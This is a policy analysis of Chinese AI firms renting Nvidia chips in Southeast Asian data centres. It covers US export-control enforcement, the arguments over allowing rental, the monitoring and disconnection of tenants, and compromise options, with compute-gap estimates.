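Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many developers train models abroad and run them at home. Caijing's article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, also reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in a social media post of training its models on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand.

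The network delay between China and a rented data center matters little once the training data has arrived, although ChinaTalk cited it as a reason to doubt that rented chips could support large training runs. Renting Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, has more serious drawbacks. According to Tom's Hardware, developers may have to queue, accept fewer chips than they want, and give up some freedom to customize the machines.

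Noah Tan points out that the 2,300 chips INF Tech used in Jakarta were far too few to train a new frontier model. But by total processing performance (TPP), they equal about 5,800 H100s, which would need about three weeks to complete the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Other deals are larger. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

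There is much less public evidence of military and intelligence use. Noah Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through an intermediary to use A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud for an unspecified project, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about 58 days. Zhejiang Lab considered a similar purchase for its own language model but did not make it.

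Neither case shows military use. A university can do military research, but the report doesn't say that this one used the rented chips for it. The lack of a documented case is not very reassuring because, according to ChinaTalk, military AI use leaves "essentially no public trace".

The Chinese military can benefit from rented chips without renting any itself. A commercial developer can train a model in Johor, and the military can later run a copy on its own chips in China. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models for free. Restricting rentals could delay the best of these models, but it wouldn't stop the military from using the ones already published or free American models.

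In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Sam Bresnick (2026) raises the commercial concern that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread around the world. The November rule does little about this, because a Singapore company can still run a free Chinese model for its own customers.

**Enforcement.** BIS has a better chance of finding a large rental than a small one. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would need roughly 60 megawatts and $2.5 billion of servers, so the cluster would be hard to hide from suppliers and lenders. A thousand H100s divided among three resellers would be much easier to hide. Restrictions meant to slow the largest training runs can still largely succeed if BIS misses many small rentals, but a few missed rentals could be enough to defeat restrictions meant to keep every military laboratory off American chips.

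The price of renting a B300, a newer relative of the B200, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute figures in The Business Times. Liquid Compute's chief executive said Asian data centers were trying to sell their capacity to American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). This suggests that operators expect to lose Chinese tenants, though the 7 percent fall in price could have other causes.

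### The case for allowing rental

Nvidia is the best-known defender of rental. In a statement to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, it said that supplying cloud providers outside the restricted countries would bring home tens of billions of dollars, and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, takes the opposing side. He complained that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

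Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the AI developer Anthropic on opposite sides of the wider dispute over chip controls. Huang's side argues that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States has a short time to use its lead, because AI systems may soon build their own successors. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese models trained on them.

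The revenue argument is weaker while AI chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell a server meant for Johor to a buyer in Texas instead, it loses little when the Malaysian order falls through. Malaysian operators lose much more, because they can't move their data centers. The argument would become stronger if demand for chips fell, or if operators in Asia began to buy Chinese chips. Noah Tan thinks the cost of checking customers could push operators to do that, but notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export.

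The claim that a ban would speed up Chinese chip development has a similar weakness. Beijing was already telling companies to use domestic chips before the rule, and Chinese chip designers have buyers for far more chips than they can supply. Garcia Herrero writes that AI chips must now compete with phone and car chips for space in the factories of SMIC, China's leading chip maker. A ban can add to demand and political support for the industry, but it doesn't immediately provide new factories or memory.

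Retaliation is a more serious risk. When the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, Noah Tan reports, and American weapons makers depend on them. The truce that followed expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before operators must have licenses for their existing Chinese customers.

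### Watching tenants and cutting them off

Defenders of rental also argue that it gives Washington more control than a sale does, because a tenant can be monitored and disconnected. Noah Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, which could reveal what Chinese developers are working on. But the law is much less useful for monitoring the customers of an independent Malaysian operator, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States for this reason. BIS did not map the trade until the summer of 2026, though intelligence agencies may know more than it does.

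The power to cut off access had hardly been used. Noah Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used license conditions to restrict remote access, and many of the chips in Southeast Asia had no license to attach conditions to. Disconnecting a Chinese tenant was up to the operator, who would lose the rent by doing it.

The closest thing to a test case is Megaspeed, which American officials had been investigating since 2024. Malaysia did not advise data centre operators to stop serving it until November 2026, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported. A power that takes this long to use would do little to stop a 90-day training run.

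There may have been good reasons to wait. Noah Tan argues that Washington can use this threat only once and should save it for when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. But disconnecting a tenant stops only its future work. The Hangzhou company would keep any trained model it had already downloaded.

### Middle courses

A higher size limit would exempt most rentals and focus on the largest training runs. Noah Tan suggests that BIS review only clusters big enough to train frontier models. If BIS defined such a cluster as one that can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed to reach the limit. Their combined TPP would be about 515 million, or 43 times the November threshold.

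Such a limit would spare many operators the cost of applying for licenses, and BIS would have fewer cases to examine. It would also let Chinese companies rent tens of thousands of chips to serve users or train models just behind the frontier. A developer could stay below the limit by training for a year instead of 90 days, unless BIS also counted chip-hours.

Licensing with monitoring would let Chinese companies rent more chips under certain conditions. Rhodium Group examines a policy that sends Chinese tenants to large American cloud companies, which the US government can supervise more easily. BIS could do this under the existing rule by approving applications from American companies and refusing most others. It could ask for the tenant's name, regular usage records and the right to end the service. Malaysian operators could reasonably call this preference for American companies unfair.

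Rhodium Group compares that policy with strict enforcement by estimating how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

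Restricting rental accounts for only part of the difference, because the strict policy also stops smuggling and ends sales of H200s to China. Rhodium Group estimates that the three measures together raise the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If rentals make up 32 percent of China's computing power that year, losing all of them would raise the gap to only about 9 times. By 2030, the growth of Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy.

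The AI Overwatch Act would affect rental indirectly, by letting Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to China. If Congress blocked those sales, Chinese developers would have more reason to apply for licensed rentals.

BIS could instead ban only certain uses, such as work for the military. Such a ban would fit the security argument most closely and harm Chinese shops and video companies least. But an operator of bare servers can't see what its tenant is training, and a model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army. A ban on particular customers would be easier to apply, though the military could still get a copy of a model from a customer that was allowed to rent chips.
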